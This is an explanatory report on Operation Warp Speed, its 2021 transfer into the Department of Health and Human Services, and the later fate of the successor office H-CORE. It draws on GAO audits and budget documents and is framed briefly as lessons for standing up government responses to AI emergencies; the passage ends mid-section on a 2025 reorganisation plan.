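# Temporary Emergency Commands and Standing Bodies: Operation Warp Speed, Its Successors and Planning for AI Emergencies

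## What Operation Warp Speed was, and what "ad hoc" and "standing" mean

Operation Warp Speed was a US government program to speed up the development, manufacture and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020, and two federal departments ran it jointly: Health and Human Services (HHS) and Defense. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, 210 days after the announcement. The Biden administration renamed the program the Countermeasures Acceleration Group (CAG) in spring 2021. The two departments dissolved it on 31 December 2021 and passed its duties to a new office inside HHS.

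Governments now face a similar choice about AI. They can build a command when an AI emergency comes, or keep a body ready beforehand. An AI emergency is a fast-moving event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or failure threatens serious harm and needs a government response. The United States had some months to put a command together during the pandemic, but an AI emergency might not allow that much time.

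### The program and its results

The heads of the two departments oversaw the program jointly: Alex Azar for HHS and Mark Esper for Defense when it began, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet Warp Speed* (2020). Under them Moncef Slaoui served as chief adviser and the Army general Gustave Perna as chief operating officer. The partnership rested on a memorandum of understanding that the two secretaries signed on 5 June 2020, three weeks after the announcement. (One passage of GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal programs for Congress, puts the announcement in April 2020. The audit's own summary has the partnership starting in May, and so do GAO's other audits.)

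HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gives the goal as producing and delivering 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022) gives a larger target of 300 million *regimens*, enough for every American. John Hall was the senior Defense Department representative in the group for its last half-year, and Nate Packard was its deputy chief of staff. The difference matters because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines each took two doses per person, so 300 million doses of them would have covered only 150 million people.

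The program saved time mainly by paying for steps to run at the same time. A company normally waits for trial results before it scales up production, since a failed trial makes the investment worthless. The government took on much of that risk by paying for manufacturing while the trials were still running. HHS said this raised the financial risk but not the product risk. The vaccines still had to succeed in large trials, and the public would lose the money spent on any that failed. Officials also spread the risk across several vaccine technologies. They picked 14 candidates out of more than 100 in development and ended up backing six companies. By January 2022 the FDA had authorised or licensed the vaccines from Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen, while AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi were still waiting.

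Hall and Packard report the program's scale as its officers counted it. By the end of 2021, it had coordinated contracts worth more than $46 billion, procured 1.6 billion doses, and delivered 582 million doses in the United States and 150 million abroad. The federal program that supplies childhood vaccines typically distributes about 80 million doses a year, so the domestic deliveries equal roughly seven years of its usual distribution. Hall and Packard cite a public federal data tracker and Senate testimony for the dose counts, but the contract total comes from internal files that the public could not see when the article appeared. The article is also admiring, and its subtitle compares the program to the Manhattan Project.

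GAO's figures are broadly consistent with the officers', though. GAO counted 1.7 billion doses under contract in October 2021, including 1.2 billion doses of vaccines that the FDA had authorised or licensed. It also found at least $29.8 billion in obligations for vaccines by the end of September 2021. The officers' total of $46 billion is much higher, but it also includes treatments and diagnostics and ends three months later.

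The first doses arrived before January 2021, as planned, but the rest took longer. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reported that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021. By September 2021 the government had acquired more than 673 million doses of the three authorised vaccines, enough for 373 million people, which meets either version of the target.

The best-known estimate of lives saved is that vaccination averted 1.1 million deaths in the United States by November 2021. It comes from *The U.S. COVID-19 Vaccination Program at One Year*, by Eric Schneider and colleagues, which the Commonwealth Fund published in December 2021. Hall and Packard credit those lives to the program's vaccines and treatments, but the estimate covers only vaccination. Schneider and colleagues used an agent-based model, which simulates individual people as they meet and infect one another.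 They fitted it to the reported course of the pandemic, then ran it again without vaccination. The second run produced about 1.1 million more deaths and 10.3 million more hospital admissions. It assumes that Americans would have kept reopening schools and businesses while the Delta variant spread through an unvaccinated country. New restrictions would have reduced deaths, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge, while overwhelmed hospitals would have increased them.

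Later estimates differ widely. A second Commonwealth Fund study estimated that vaccines averted 3.2 million American deaths through November 2022, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved US $1.15 trillion, 3 million lives*. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* estimated 2.5 million deaths averted worldwide between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. The global estimate is lower than the American one even though it covers a longer period, which is a sign of how much the results depend on the modelling. Both studies still find a large benefit.

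More importantly, the American estimates compare vaccination with no vaccination, so they do not isolate the effect of Operation Warp Speed. Some vaccine would very probably have arrived without the program. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) shows that Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, was the only one of the six companies that took no federal money for development. Instead, the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Moderna's first trial began on 16 March 2020, two months before the program existed. The program presumably brought vaccines sooner and in larger quantity, but these studies cannot show how many of the deaths were averted as a result.

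None of this has hurt the program's reputation as an example to follow. In September 2025, Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, wrote in the academy's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* that the program should serve as a model for partnerships between government and industry, especially in health emergencies. Anyone taking that advice has to know which parts of the program were new in 2020 and which already existed.

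### Four terms and four parts

An *ad hoc command* is a temporary body that a government creates for one crisis, with its own leaders and an expected end. Operation Warp Speed fits this definition well because it had its own leaders and the June 2020 memorandum was due to end on 31 January 2021, though the two departments extended it twice. A *standing body* is a permanent organisation that exists before a crisis and has the job of acting in one. One example is the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that pays for late-stage development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies.

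*Standing authority* is legal power, already in force, to act in an emergency, whether or not anyone is available to use it. *Readiness*, which is easily confused with it, is the ability to act at once, and it requires trained people, money, contracts and data links as well as legal power. In 2016, for example, Congress gave the Defense Department a pilot power to buy through "commercial solutions openings", a procedure close to the way private companies buy from one another. The military contracting offices that served Operation Warp Speed first used it more than three years later, during the pandemic, to expand vaccine-vial production and acquire treatments. Officials told GAO that some of the techniques they were trying for the first time required a high level of contracting expertise and a good deal of staff effort, so the offices' ability to use the authority quickly depended on their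 staff.

Either kind of organisation needs four things:

- legal power, meaning the right to spend, contract, set priorities or permit what the law would otherwise forbid;
- money;
- people with the right training;
- working links, meaning contracts, data systems and relationships with the companies whose help it will need.

### What was temporary in Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed relied mostly on legal powers that predated COVID-19, including those that mattered most to its vaccine contracts. Emergency use authorisation, which lets the FDA allow a vaccine before full licensing, was already in statute, as was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which officials used to give vaccine contracts priority for scarce supplies. The Defense Department signed five of the six vaccine companies through "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that are exempt from most federal purchasing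 rules and also predate the pandemic. Two departments set up the command itself by agreement. Congress also passed four emergency laws that provided new authorities and flexibility as well as money, according to HHS testimony of July 2020 in CDC's *Operation Warp Speed*.

Operation Warp Speed spent emergency money through permanent agencies. Congress directed almost $10 billion to the effort through emergency spending laws, including the CARES Act of March 2020, and provided other flexible funding. Hall and Packard acknowledge that the program never ran short of money, and they warn that some of its methods may not work in ordinary times for that reason. More than $6.5 billion of the $10 billion went through BARDA, and $3 billion went to research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Because HHS already had staff whose job was to fund vaccine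 companies, it did not have to wait for an emergency command to be set up. It announced $456 million for Janssen's vaccine on 30 March 2020 and up to $483 million for Moderna's on 16 April. Operation Warp Speed took over these investments about a month or more after HHS had made them.

The program borrowed its staff from existing agencies. By September 2021 Defense had assigned 76 officials to it from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. HHS generally did not assign a fixed number, but it told GAO that hundreds of its employees had worked on the effort from within their own agencies. Two permanent Defense organisations, the Army Contracting Command and an office that buys equipment against chemical, biological and nuclear threats, awarded the vaccine contracts on behalf of HHS. NIH scientists had developed the Moderna vaccine with the company, and NIH oversaw the trial protocols. The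 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, worked with the states on distribution. The new element was the leadership group, which coordinated all of these bodies and could settle a dispute between them the same day.

A permanent office can have the right skills to support an emergency program but too few staff. The biological defence office could spare only 10 to 12 employees to support Operation Warp Speed directly, and it asked them to work longer hours. It received authority to take on about 75 more employees and contractors only around May 2021, when three vaccines were already in use.

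Working links are the most mixed of the four. Some had been in place for years. In August 2020 the program named the McKesson Corporation as its central vaccine distributor. According to HHS, this required no new contract because CDC had signed one with McKesson in 2016, after competitive bidding, with an option for distributing vaccine in a pandemic. McKesson had done the same job in the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–10. BARDA had supported Janssen's earlier Ebola vaccine, which used the same underlying technology as the company's COVID-19 candidate. BARDA had also backed two manufacturing centres to which HHS gave large orders in June and July 2020.

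The data links, by contrast, hardly existed. No single federal system could track vaccine across the 64 states, territories and cities that would receive it. The program had to build one, including a planning and tracking platform called Tiberius, and connect it to other systems through more than 110 interfaces. Hall and Packard report that this took just under seven months. That is fast for government software, but it was nearly the whole interval between the program's launch and the first authorised vaccine, so the system was ready at about the same time as the doses. If a vaccine had arrived in September, the country might have had no good way to track it.

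Each of the four parts can therefore be ad hoc or standing, regardless of the others. They also cost different amounts to keep. A law costs little to maintain, while trained staff draw salaries every year, whether or not there is a crisis. An option in a contract, like the one CDC held with McKesson, falls in between because the government arranges the link in advance but pays for most of the work only if it uses the option. A government could keep standing legal powers and supply contracts but appoint leaders only when an emergency begins. It could also set up a permanent office without giving it the people or money to do anything.

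Hall and Packard write that the military took such a large part because, in April 2020, the Department of Defense was the only federal entity with the planning, logistics and contracting capabilities the mission needed. They add that this need not be true next time. The command could be temporary because a very large permanent department had trained people to lend. When no one already has a needed skill or system, an ad hoc command must build it during the crisis, as Operation Warp Speed did with its data.

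## Winding up a temporary command: the 2021 transfer to the health department

Operation Warp Speed relied partly on military officers whom the Department of Defense would want back, so in 2021 the department and HHS had to decide who would do the work once the officers left. They chose *absorption*, the transfer of a temporary command's duties into a permanent department. The two departments spent the second half of the year on the transfer, while the Delta and then the Omicron variant spread, and GAO doubted that HHS was ready at the end.

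### The name and the end dates

The first memorandum was due to end on 31 January 2021, eleven days into the new presidency. GAO reports that on 14 January the two departments extended the partnership until May. The next day the Biden team announced it would drop the name. Jen Psaki, the incoming press secretary, cited an "urgent need to address the failures of the Trump team approach to vaccine distribution", according to NPR's *Biden Administration Will Rename 'Operation Warp Speed,' Citing Trump 'Failures'* (2021). The country had fallen well short of the goal of immunising 20 million people by the end of 2020. Psaki gave no new name, but said many of the same civil servants would stay on in a different structure.

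Most of the changes were in leadership. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, replaced Moncef Slaoui, who resigned at the Biden team's request and agreed to stay another month for the handover. General Perna kept his post. Kessler was to work on vaccine supply from within HHS, while a White House team under Jeff Zients ran the vaccination effort, according to CNN reporting carried in KVIA's *Biden administration to retire 'Operation Warp Speed' moniker*. Giving the injections had never been part of Operation Warp Speed's mission, as Perna (2021) told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February, although officers had helped the CDC and the states to prepare. The new administration therefore kept most of the existing program and put the White House in charge of vaccination, which had gone badly.

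For about three months the program had no settled name. FDAnews' *Zients Fronts Biden Administration's Restructured Operation Warp Speed* called it an initiative "in search of a new name", and Perna testified as chief operating officer of the "Federal COVID-19 Response for Vaccine and Therapeutics". Sources differ on when it became the Countermeasures Acceleration Group. GAO's *The Players* (2021) dates the renaming to April 2021, and Hall and Packard date it to 1 May. Both dates refer to the same memorandum, which the departments agreed on in April and which took effect on 1 May, as the January extension was running out.

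The April memorandum made the Secretary of HHS responsible for the CAG's overall direction but left Defense in charge of most of the vaccine work. Defense was to appoint the directors of vaccine development, of security, and of supply, production and distribution. HHS led on treatments, and the two departments shared contracting. The memorandum also required the CAG to dissolve by 31 December 2021. Defense therefore had eight months to run the larger part of the program and transfer it to HHS, which had not been running that part.

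The departments had to write a joint plan for moving each Defense activity to HHS, with milestones to show when HHS was ready. They were to set the milestones by August, begin the transfer in the autumn and keep vaccine support going throughout.

Defense was to keep one function, purchasing for HHS, for longer. On 20 May 2021 the two deputy secretaries, Kathleen Hicks for Defense and Andrea Palm for HHS, signed a separate memorandum that would continue this work until at least 30 September 2023. According to the Department of Defense (2021), HHS would send its requests to a small Defense office, which would choose the most suitable legal authority and conclude the agreement with the company. Defense had already handled more than $26 billion of purchases for HHS since the start of the pandemic, and HHS could not easily have taken this over by December. In September 2020 GAO had found that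 it could be hard for HHS to hire people who knew how to contract under the Defense Production Act.

### From the plan to the handover

In July 2021 the CAG set up a transfer team with one co-chair from each department. Its plan divided the work into nine "lines of effort", from budgets to the supply chain. The Office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS responsible for health emergencies, led the transfer for the department. It later became the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. A new office inside ASPR, the HHS Coordination Operations and Response Element (H-CORE), would take over all of the CAG's duties. Officials told GAO in July that H-CORE would last at least as long as the pandemic, but did not say whether it would be permanent.

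The CAG's workload grew while the departments were planning to close the group. Demand for antibody treatments rose twentyfold during the summer's Delta surge, according to Senate testimony by Dawn O'Connell (2021), the assistant secretary who headed ASPR. In September the CAG began managing the distribution of treatments. By early November it was also sending out booster doses and the first vaccines for children aged five to eleven. Hall and Packard write that events such as the spread of Delta threatened several times to delay the transfer. The CAG's leaders decided that the risk was "more psychological than anything else" and kept to the plan. The federal government had no established process for moving a critical mission from one department to another. Hall and Packard advise anyone who tries it again to allow more time, because each department has its own procedures.

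Training on the nine lines had begun by 15 October, using a method the officers called "left-seat, right-seat". For about a month, Defense officials led the work and taught their HHS counterparts. Then the HHS officials took the lead and the Defense officials assisted. This kind of training can pass on habits and contacts that a manual leaves out, but only if the successors are already in place. On 4 November O'Connell told the Senate health committee that HHS had identified a permanent chief operating officer, who had not yet started, and that it was still hiring for other key positions. Someone who started in late November would have had about five weeks before the CAG dissolved, barely longer than the first stage of the training.

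HHS also hired LMI, a government contractor. Cumby (2021), in *LMI Selected to Support HHS ASPR's Countermeasures Acceleration Group*, announced a two-year, $24 million contract for LMI to provide experts in medical logistics, supply chains and biomedical engineering. This is probably the contract that HHS told GAO it had awarded on 15 October to fill gaps in supply and distribution work.

The deputy secretaries, who had met every month to review progress, made the final decision. On 7 December they determined that the CAG had finished all the key transition tasks. The memorandum expired on 31 December. Eleven days later O'Connell (2022) told the Senate that HHS had "successfully completed" the transfer on 1 January.

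### What GAO found

GAO published its audit of the transfer on 19 January 2022. The auditors read the April memorandum, the July plan and the transfer documents for the separate lines of effort. They compared these with practices GAO had identified in earlier work on government reorganisations, such as setting milestones and checking that the organisation taking over has the staff it needs. They also interviewed officials, and all six vaccine companies gave interviews or written answers. The auditors checked preparation and paperwork. They did not measure whether vaccine deliveries slowed down after the transfer, and could hardly have done so within three weeks.

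GAO approved of the joint team and the plan but was concerned about milestones, staffing and the schedule. The table shows what the departments could document for each line when HHS took over.

| Line of effort | Evidence on milestones | HHS staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Comptroller (budgets) | Specific milestones | Sufficient |
| External affairs | Specific milestones | Sufficient after one hire |
| Vaccine and treatment development and manufacturing | Approval by a senior official, no specific milestones | Sufficient |
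| Supply, production and distribution | Approval only, with some tasks unfinished | Gap, no strategy |
| Analytics and information technology | Approval only, with some tasks unfinished | Gap, no strategy |
| Security and assurance | Approval only | Gap, no strategy |
| Distribution of treatments | Approval only | Gap, no strategy |
| Research and clinical trials | None; HHS said its own staff already supported this work | No assessment |
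| Legal | None; HHS said its own staff already supported this work | No assessment |

GAO names only two of the four staffing gaps, security and supply, and the other two are inferred by elimination. The last two rows are also somewhat uncertain because CAG officials had told GAO in October that Defense led all nine lines.

The gap in supply, production and distribution mattered most, because this line managed the movement of vaccine from the factories to the states. Defense had also lent people to vaccine plants as temporary quality-control staff. HHS lacked staff with the necessary logistics and communication skills. On 1 December it had not taken over any of the line's responsibilities and was still waiting for its contractor's people to arrive. Six days later the deputy secretaries declared the key tasks complete. Both may be true, because the transfer document for this line had Defense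 personnel continuing the work after 31 December. In that case, the departments had arranged for the work to be done, but HHS was not yet doing it.

HHS's own assessment found that it lacked the necessary security staff and would need several more contractors, but it had no documented strategy for getting them. Any health department would have found the existing security team hard to replace. An Army brigadier general had led it, working with the FBI, the US Marshals and the intelligence agencies, and the marshals had escorted more than 400 shipments. Hall and Packard suggest that Defense may be the only department with enough capability and authority to protect the industry from foreign threats.

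GAO also criticised HHS for having no schedule for the remaining vaccine work. Since June 2020, the CAG had kept a master schedule that covered hundreds of tasks, from clinical trials to deliveries. HHS stopped using it when the supporting contract ended and planned to rely instead on the teams that already worked with each vaccine company.

By GAO's own account, the old schedule was not much of a loss. A sound schedule links each task to those that depend on it, so that an early delay changes the final date. In June 2021 about 41 percent of the CAG's unfinished tasks lacked such a link. One study was due to take 72 days but could have taken 300 without changing the vaccine's expected completion date. The start of a final-stage trial could have slipped by 667 days before the schedule showed any delay to the vaccine. CAG officials replied that they had never meant to complete the schedule,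 since work was already under way and they often had no reliable estimates from the companies or agencies. They still found it useful for sharing assumed dates among the many organisations involved.

The program had delivered its vaccines anyway, so something other than the schedule must have kept the work coordinated. Hall and Packard describe a meeting every morning where every state and partner could speak to the CAG's leaders. Such meetings can work very well while the same people attend, but they leave a successor with little written explanation of which tasks depend on which.

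### The departments' reply and what GAO later accepted

When GAO sent the departments a draft in early December, the CAG had final milestones for only two of the nine lines, about four months after its own deadline for setting them. HHS rejected two of the draft recommendations, on milestones and on staffing, because it had since completed the transfer and its staffing assessments. It sent GAO memos recording that a senior official had reviewed the milestones and approved the takeover. HHS officials said they had kept adjusting the milestones during the transfer.

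GAO dropped the recommendation on milestones, since the transfer had already happened. It rewrote the one on staffing to ask for strategies to fill the gaps that the assessments had found. It said it remained concerned that HHS had not demonstrated its readiness. That seems fair, because an outsider cannot check whether a department met milestones that it kept changing and did not list. Defense accepted both recommendations addressed to it, while maintaining that the departments had met the milestones by the end of December. (GAO's later web page on the audit states that Defense did not concur, which conflicts with the published audit.)

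The deadline was less firm than the memorandum suggested. In Rappler's *Congressional watchdog warns health agency unprepared to take over COVID-19 vaccine program* (2022), a Reuters report on the draft, an unnamed senior official called 31 December "an aspirational deadline" and said the government would not "just drop the ball" if HHS was not ready. The Pentagon said it no longer helped with vaccine transport but was still awarding contracts with HHS and giving limited on-the-job training in a few areas. HHS said some Defense employees had transferred to it but did not say how many.

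This continued help makes it difficult to judge who was right about HHS's readiness. In her January testimony, O'Connell said vaccination was continuing at 90,000 locations while H-CORE sent the new antiviral pills to every state, and neither HHS nor GAO reported an interruption. But O'Connell was describing her own office's work. GAO had asked whether HHS had the staff to do the work itself, and it is not possible to tell from the first weeks of 2022 because Defense was still supporting it.

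GAO has since closed all five recommendations:

- On staffing, HHS adopted a strategy in June 2023, almost eighteen months after the transfer. The first step was to turn temporary hires and borrowed staff into permanent employees, and by November 2024 HHS reported that it had converted all of those positions. GAO counted this as implemented.
- On Defense support for HHS's staffing, GAO also recorded the recommendation as implemented. HHS said that the two departments had coordinated early on and that it then needed no further help.
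- On the schedule, GAO never accepted that HHS had met the standard. HHS officials demonstrated a final version in May 2025, and GAO concluded that it still fell short. By then the vaccine work had been over for more than a year, so GAO closed the recommendation as no longer valid.
- On the review of lessons, GAO closed both recommendations, one to each department, after HHS documented that it had consulted people outside the CAG.

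The staffing recommendation matters most for the choice between temporary and standing bodies. GAO wanted HHS to have a strategy in place to prevent interruptions in early 2022, during the Omicron wave, but HHS did not adopt one until mid-2023.

### Lessons, records and data

The April memorandum also required a joint review of lessons from the program, which the CAG began in August 2021. It planned to have every official describe significant challenges and best practices before leaving, through exit interviews and a report on each line of effort. The CAG needed such a record because its people changed so often. Slaoui had left early in 2021 and Perna in June, and Hall and Packard served only from June to December. Defense officials already kept a "Continuity Book" of missions, work streams and lessons for newcomers.

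GAO objected that the plan collected views only from inside the CAG. In GAO's own interviews, representatives of two vaccine companies said that they had sometimes had to report the same information several times to different agencies, or to different groups within one agency, which left them unsure who in the government was responsible for decisions, although coordination improved over time. Another company said its suppliers had warned that priority orders under the Defense Production Act could disrupt production. People inside a command may not notice these problems because companies and their suppliers are the ones who deal with them.

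The insiders were frank about some other failures, and Hall and Packard quote Perna calling the communication strategy "ineffective". The planners had assumed that public health was apolitical and at first assigned no public relations staff to the team. They also expected people to welcome the speed of the vaccine program, but it made some more hesitant to get vaccinated.

It is harder to tell what became of these lessons. The CAG's final report is dated 28 January 2022, four weeks after the group dissolved. Neither that report nor the file of lessons behind it was public when Hall and Packard wrote. HHS finalised a draft of its own review in March 2022, but did not show GAO how it had used the views of vaccine companies and other agencies until November 2024. Perna and other CAG leaders had recommended a comprehensive bipartisan review, which would have reached a wider audience than an internal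 file.

The transfer of Tiberius, the vaccine-tracking platform the program built in 2020, went more smoothly. States used it to see how much vaccine they could order each week, so HHS could not switch it off. The department moved management of the platform to the CDC and extended a key software contract until at least July 2022. CAG officials estimated that the system would cost about $32 million a year to maintain.

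The government owned the Tiberius software but licensed the underlying platform from Palantir, which HHS had chosen in mid-2020. In February 2022 the CDC gave Palantir a six-month, $5.3 million contract that extended its work to the distribution of treatments and to supply chains. In December 2022 the CDC gave it a five-year, $443 million contract to bring Tiberius and several other health data platforms into one shared system (Cooper, 2022, *Palantir Secures $443M CDC Tech Support Contract*). Tiberius had a permanent agency to receive it and kept the same supplier, and the engineers who maintained the platform did not have to return to the Army at the end of the year.

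### What absorption could move

Across the nine lines, HHS reported sufficient staff, or no need to transfer anything, where the work resembled what it already did: budgets, public affairs, law, clinical research and the development of medical products. All four gaps were in operational work, such as logistics, security and data analysis, where the CAG had relied on Defense. Officials could transfer duties and financial records by signing the right documents, but they could not transfer borrowed staff this way, because the staff's own department could recall them and HHS needed positions, money and suitable candidates to replace them.

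Perna counted 100 service members and Defense civilians on the team in February 2021, and GAO counted 76 in September. Although HHS is a large department, it could not quickly absorb the loss of those 76 people, because they had skills it had not needed in such numbers before 2020. A government that wants to close a temporary command on a fixed date would therefore have to start hiring replacements long before that date, or arrange for the borrowed staff to stay. In 2021 the departments did some of both, but they began hiring late.

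A memorandum also cannot easily transfer access to senior leaders. Officials in the Defense office that helped buy the vaccines told GAO that regular contact with senior leaders had cut months from normal purchasing times. The CAG had two secretaries above it and the attention of the White House, whereas H-CORE was one office within one part of HHS and would have to compete for that attention as the emergency faded.

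When an official leaves, the government can lose that person's standing with the companies. Kessler stayed on as chief science officer for a year after the CAG dissolved, and Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, said that Kessler's most valuable work was brokering deals with drugmakers. When Kessler left in January 2023, the White House had no plans to replace him. Axios' *The symbolic end of Operation Warp Speed* (2023) called his departure the "unofficial end" of the Warp Speed era, which came two years after the name was dropped and one year after the CAG dissolved. Robert Kadlec, who had headed ASPR under President Trump and worked on the program, told Axios that ending it was a mistake. He argued that companies had no incentive to prepare for changes in the virus or to pay for a vaccine against all coronaviruses, so the government would have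 to keep paying for that work.

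## Permanent on paper, ready in practice: the successor office from 2022 to 2026

When H-CORE took over the CAG's duties in January 2022, HHS had not said whether the office would outlast the pandemic. The office did, and in September 2026 its public web page, ASPR's *H-CORE*, still described it as "a permanent, nimble organizing entity". By then H-CORE had gone almost a full fiscal year without its own budget line. Its history is a fair test of whether a permanent office keeps the abilities of the temporary command it replaces.

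A standing body is ready only when it is authorised, funded, staffed and practised. It is *authorised* if a law or an official order establishes it and gives it a task, *funded* if it has money to spend in the current year, and *staffed* if suitable people fill its posts. It is *practised* if those people have recently done the task, in a real emergency or a realistic exercise. A body can lose its funding, staff and practice and still be permanent on paper.

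### Emergency work in 2022 and 2023

H-CORE began by leading the purchase and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and test kits in 2022, working with other agencies. This account comes from Penn State's *Recording* (2024), the notice of a talk on the office's first year.

ASPR counts more than 1 billion vaccine doses distributed across the country since the first authorisation. The CAG's officers had counted 582 million domestic deliveries by the end of 2021. If the two counts are comparable, more than 400 million doses went out after the handover. There is no sign of a serious interruption in these totals, though a delay of a few weeks would not show up in them. They also include any doses that Defense was still helping with.

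Delivering home tests was a new task. President Biden announced in January 2022, the month H-CORE opened, that the government would mail a billion free tests to American homes. By February 2023 ASPR and the Postal Service had delivered more than 720 million, according to HHS (2023). By then the department was also arranging for private companies to take over the development and distribution of vaccines and treatments, which would remove most of H-CORE's original work.

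HHS reported in November 2024 that it had made all the temporary and borrowed positions permanent. By then, the largest part of the emergency work was over. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), H-CORE had 34 full-time posts, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, its detailed budget request for fiscal 2027. That is fewer than half of the 76 people whom Defense alone had lent the CAG. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because H-CORE could call on colleagues elsewhere in ASPR, but the permanent office was clearly much smaller than the command.

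### ASPR becomes an operating division

On 22 July 2022 HHS announced that it would raise ASPR, H-CORE's parent organisation, from a staff division to an operating division, and the change took effect on 11 February 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Staff divisions support the Secretary with services such as finance and communications, while operating divisions, such as the FDA and CDC, run large programs of their own.

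Dawn O'Connell, who headed ASPR, had asked for its promotion. She said in an email to her staff that ASPR had taken on the national stockpile of medical supplies in 2018, the public health supply chain in 2020 and H-CORE in 2022, and that with this work it was reaching the limits of what a staff division could do. The new status would give it stronger powers to hire and to sign contracts, which another part of HHS would hand over gradually. HHS had been short of both in 2020. In fiscal 2024 Congress also began appropriating money directly to ASPR.

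The Federal Register's *Statement of Organization, Functions and Delegations of Authority* (2023) sets out the new structure. H-CORE received six offices, for plans, analytics, security, supply and distribution, vaccine development and treatment development. These correspond closely to the CAG's operational lines of effort. HHS placed other capabilities of the old command elsewhere in ASPR. The head of contracting sat in the Office of Administration, the Defense Production Act specialists sat in an office for the medical supply chain, and BARDA remained a separate office. ASPR therefore kept more of Operation Warp Speed than H-CORE alone contained, but it divided among several deputies the people whom the CAG had gathered under a single leadership group.

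### The reorganisation of July 2024

On 2 July 2024 O'Connell approved another reorganisation, effective the same day. According to the Federal Register's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2024), ASPR deleted three of H-CORE's six offices: Security and Assurance, Vaccine Development Coordination, and Therapeutics Development Coordination. It added an Office of Infectious Disease Response, kept the office for supply, production and distribution, and renamed the offices for plans and analytics.

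The case for this was reasonable. The 2023 notice had described H-CORE's products as COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and companies were taking over that market. The 2024 notice covers outbreaks and public health emergencies of any kind, so an office for infectious diseases in general suited the new task better than two offices set up for COVID-19 products.

H-CORE nonetheless lost the part that most resembled Operation Warp Speed. After July 2024, none of its offices was named for coordinating vaccine or treatment development. ASPR did not announce where the duties of the deleted offices would go. The two development offices' duties would fit most naturally in BARDA, which already managed the contracts. The security duties are harder to place. ASPR's Center for Preparedness had its own security office, which ASPR renamed "Security, Vetting, and Protection" in the same notice. But the personnel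 security work that ASPR later reported for fiscal 2025 consisted of background investigations, badges and classified rooms, which do not replace the CAG's protection of vaccine shipments.

O'Connell could make these changes with a signature because the Secretary of HHS had created H-CORE by his own decision. BARDA, by contrast, has its own section in the Public Health Service Act. A successor could have restored the three offices just as easily, or closed the rest.

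### The missing budget line

In 2023, ASPR still expected H-CORE to grow. Its *FY 2024 President's Request* included an extra $7.8 million for the office's logistics systems and new data sources. H-CORE had $15 million for fiscal 2025. ASPR's operating plan for 2026 leaves the office's funding blank, and its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* does the same for 2027.

H-CORE lost its budget line in a year when Congress increased funding for its parent, ASPR, so the loss was not simply part of a general policy of cuts. The administration had asked for $2.83 billion for ASPR in fiscal 2026, and Congress gave it $3.69 billion, $65 million more than the year before. H-CORE's line was about 0.4 percent of ASPR's budget.

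A missing line does not prove that the work stopped, because ASPR may have paid for it under another heading. The staffing tables in ASPR's 2027 request suggest that it did:

| Budget line | Fiscal 2025 posts | Fiscal 2026 posts |
|---|---|---|
| H-CORE | 34 (24 civilian, 10 military) | none |
| Preparedness and Emergency Operations | 54 (45 civilian, 9 military) | 88 (69 civilian, 19 military) |

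The second line grew by exactly 24 civilian and 10 military posts, while every other line stayed the same. ASPR does not say that these are H-CORE's posts, and one summary table in the same document still lists 54 posts for fiscal 2026. But ASPR's total of 734 posts for the programs it wants to merge in 2027 adds up only with the higher figure. The transfer is therefore very likely, at least on paper.

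It is less certain that 34 people still do H-CORE's work. The total of 734 posts also includes 11 for the Medical Reserve Corps, a volunteer program that the administration wants to abolish, so ASPR seems to have carried its old numbers forward without deciding which posts it would need.

Preparedness and Emergency Operations received $31.2 million in both years, although the number of posts rose by 34. ASPR's pay costs average about $221,000 per post, so filling all the new posts from this budget line would have left roughly $7.5 million less for contracts, exercises and equipment.

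H-CORE may have had other money to offset some of the loss. OpenOMB's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund*, a record of how the White House budget office releases funds, shows older balances set aside for H-CORE and a revision that cut them from $44.0 million to $21.9 million. In January 2026 HHS listed H-CORE among the centers whose staff could keep working through a government shutdown on multi-year funds.

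H-CORE also still had a director, Brian Mazanec. ASPR's *Leadership Biographies* listed him in June 2026 as both its head and the acting head of the Center for Preparedness, and he held both jobs in September. ASPR's *Brian Mazanec, PhD* describes H-CORE's "mission today" as coordination, logistics readiness and response in emergencies that include outbreaks and cyber attacks. That mission is broader than the CAG's, but the description does not mention developing or manufacturing vaccines.

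H-CORE therefore most likely survives as a small coordinating group that shares its leader, and probably its budget, with ASPR's preparedness staff. It will be harder to track from 2027 if Congress accepts the administration's proposal to put most of ASPR's salaries into a single budget line, because outsiders could no longer see how many posts each center has.

ASPR as a whole also has fewer people. It had 1,246 full-time posts in fiscal 2023 and asked for 1,463 for 2025, according to ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request*. The final figure for 2025 was 950. The 2023 figure may include posts that ASPR paid for with temporary COVID-19 money, so the loss of permanent staff may be smaller than these figures suggest.

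### The plan to move ASPR under the CDC

In March 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., proposed to make ASPR a subdivision of the CDC, which would have reversed its 2023 promotion. HHS then proposed, in its budget request for fiscal 2026, to move some of ASPR's programs into a new office under the Secretary, together with ARPA-H, an agency that funds high-risk health research.

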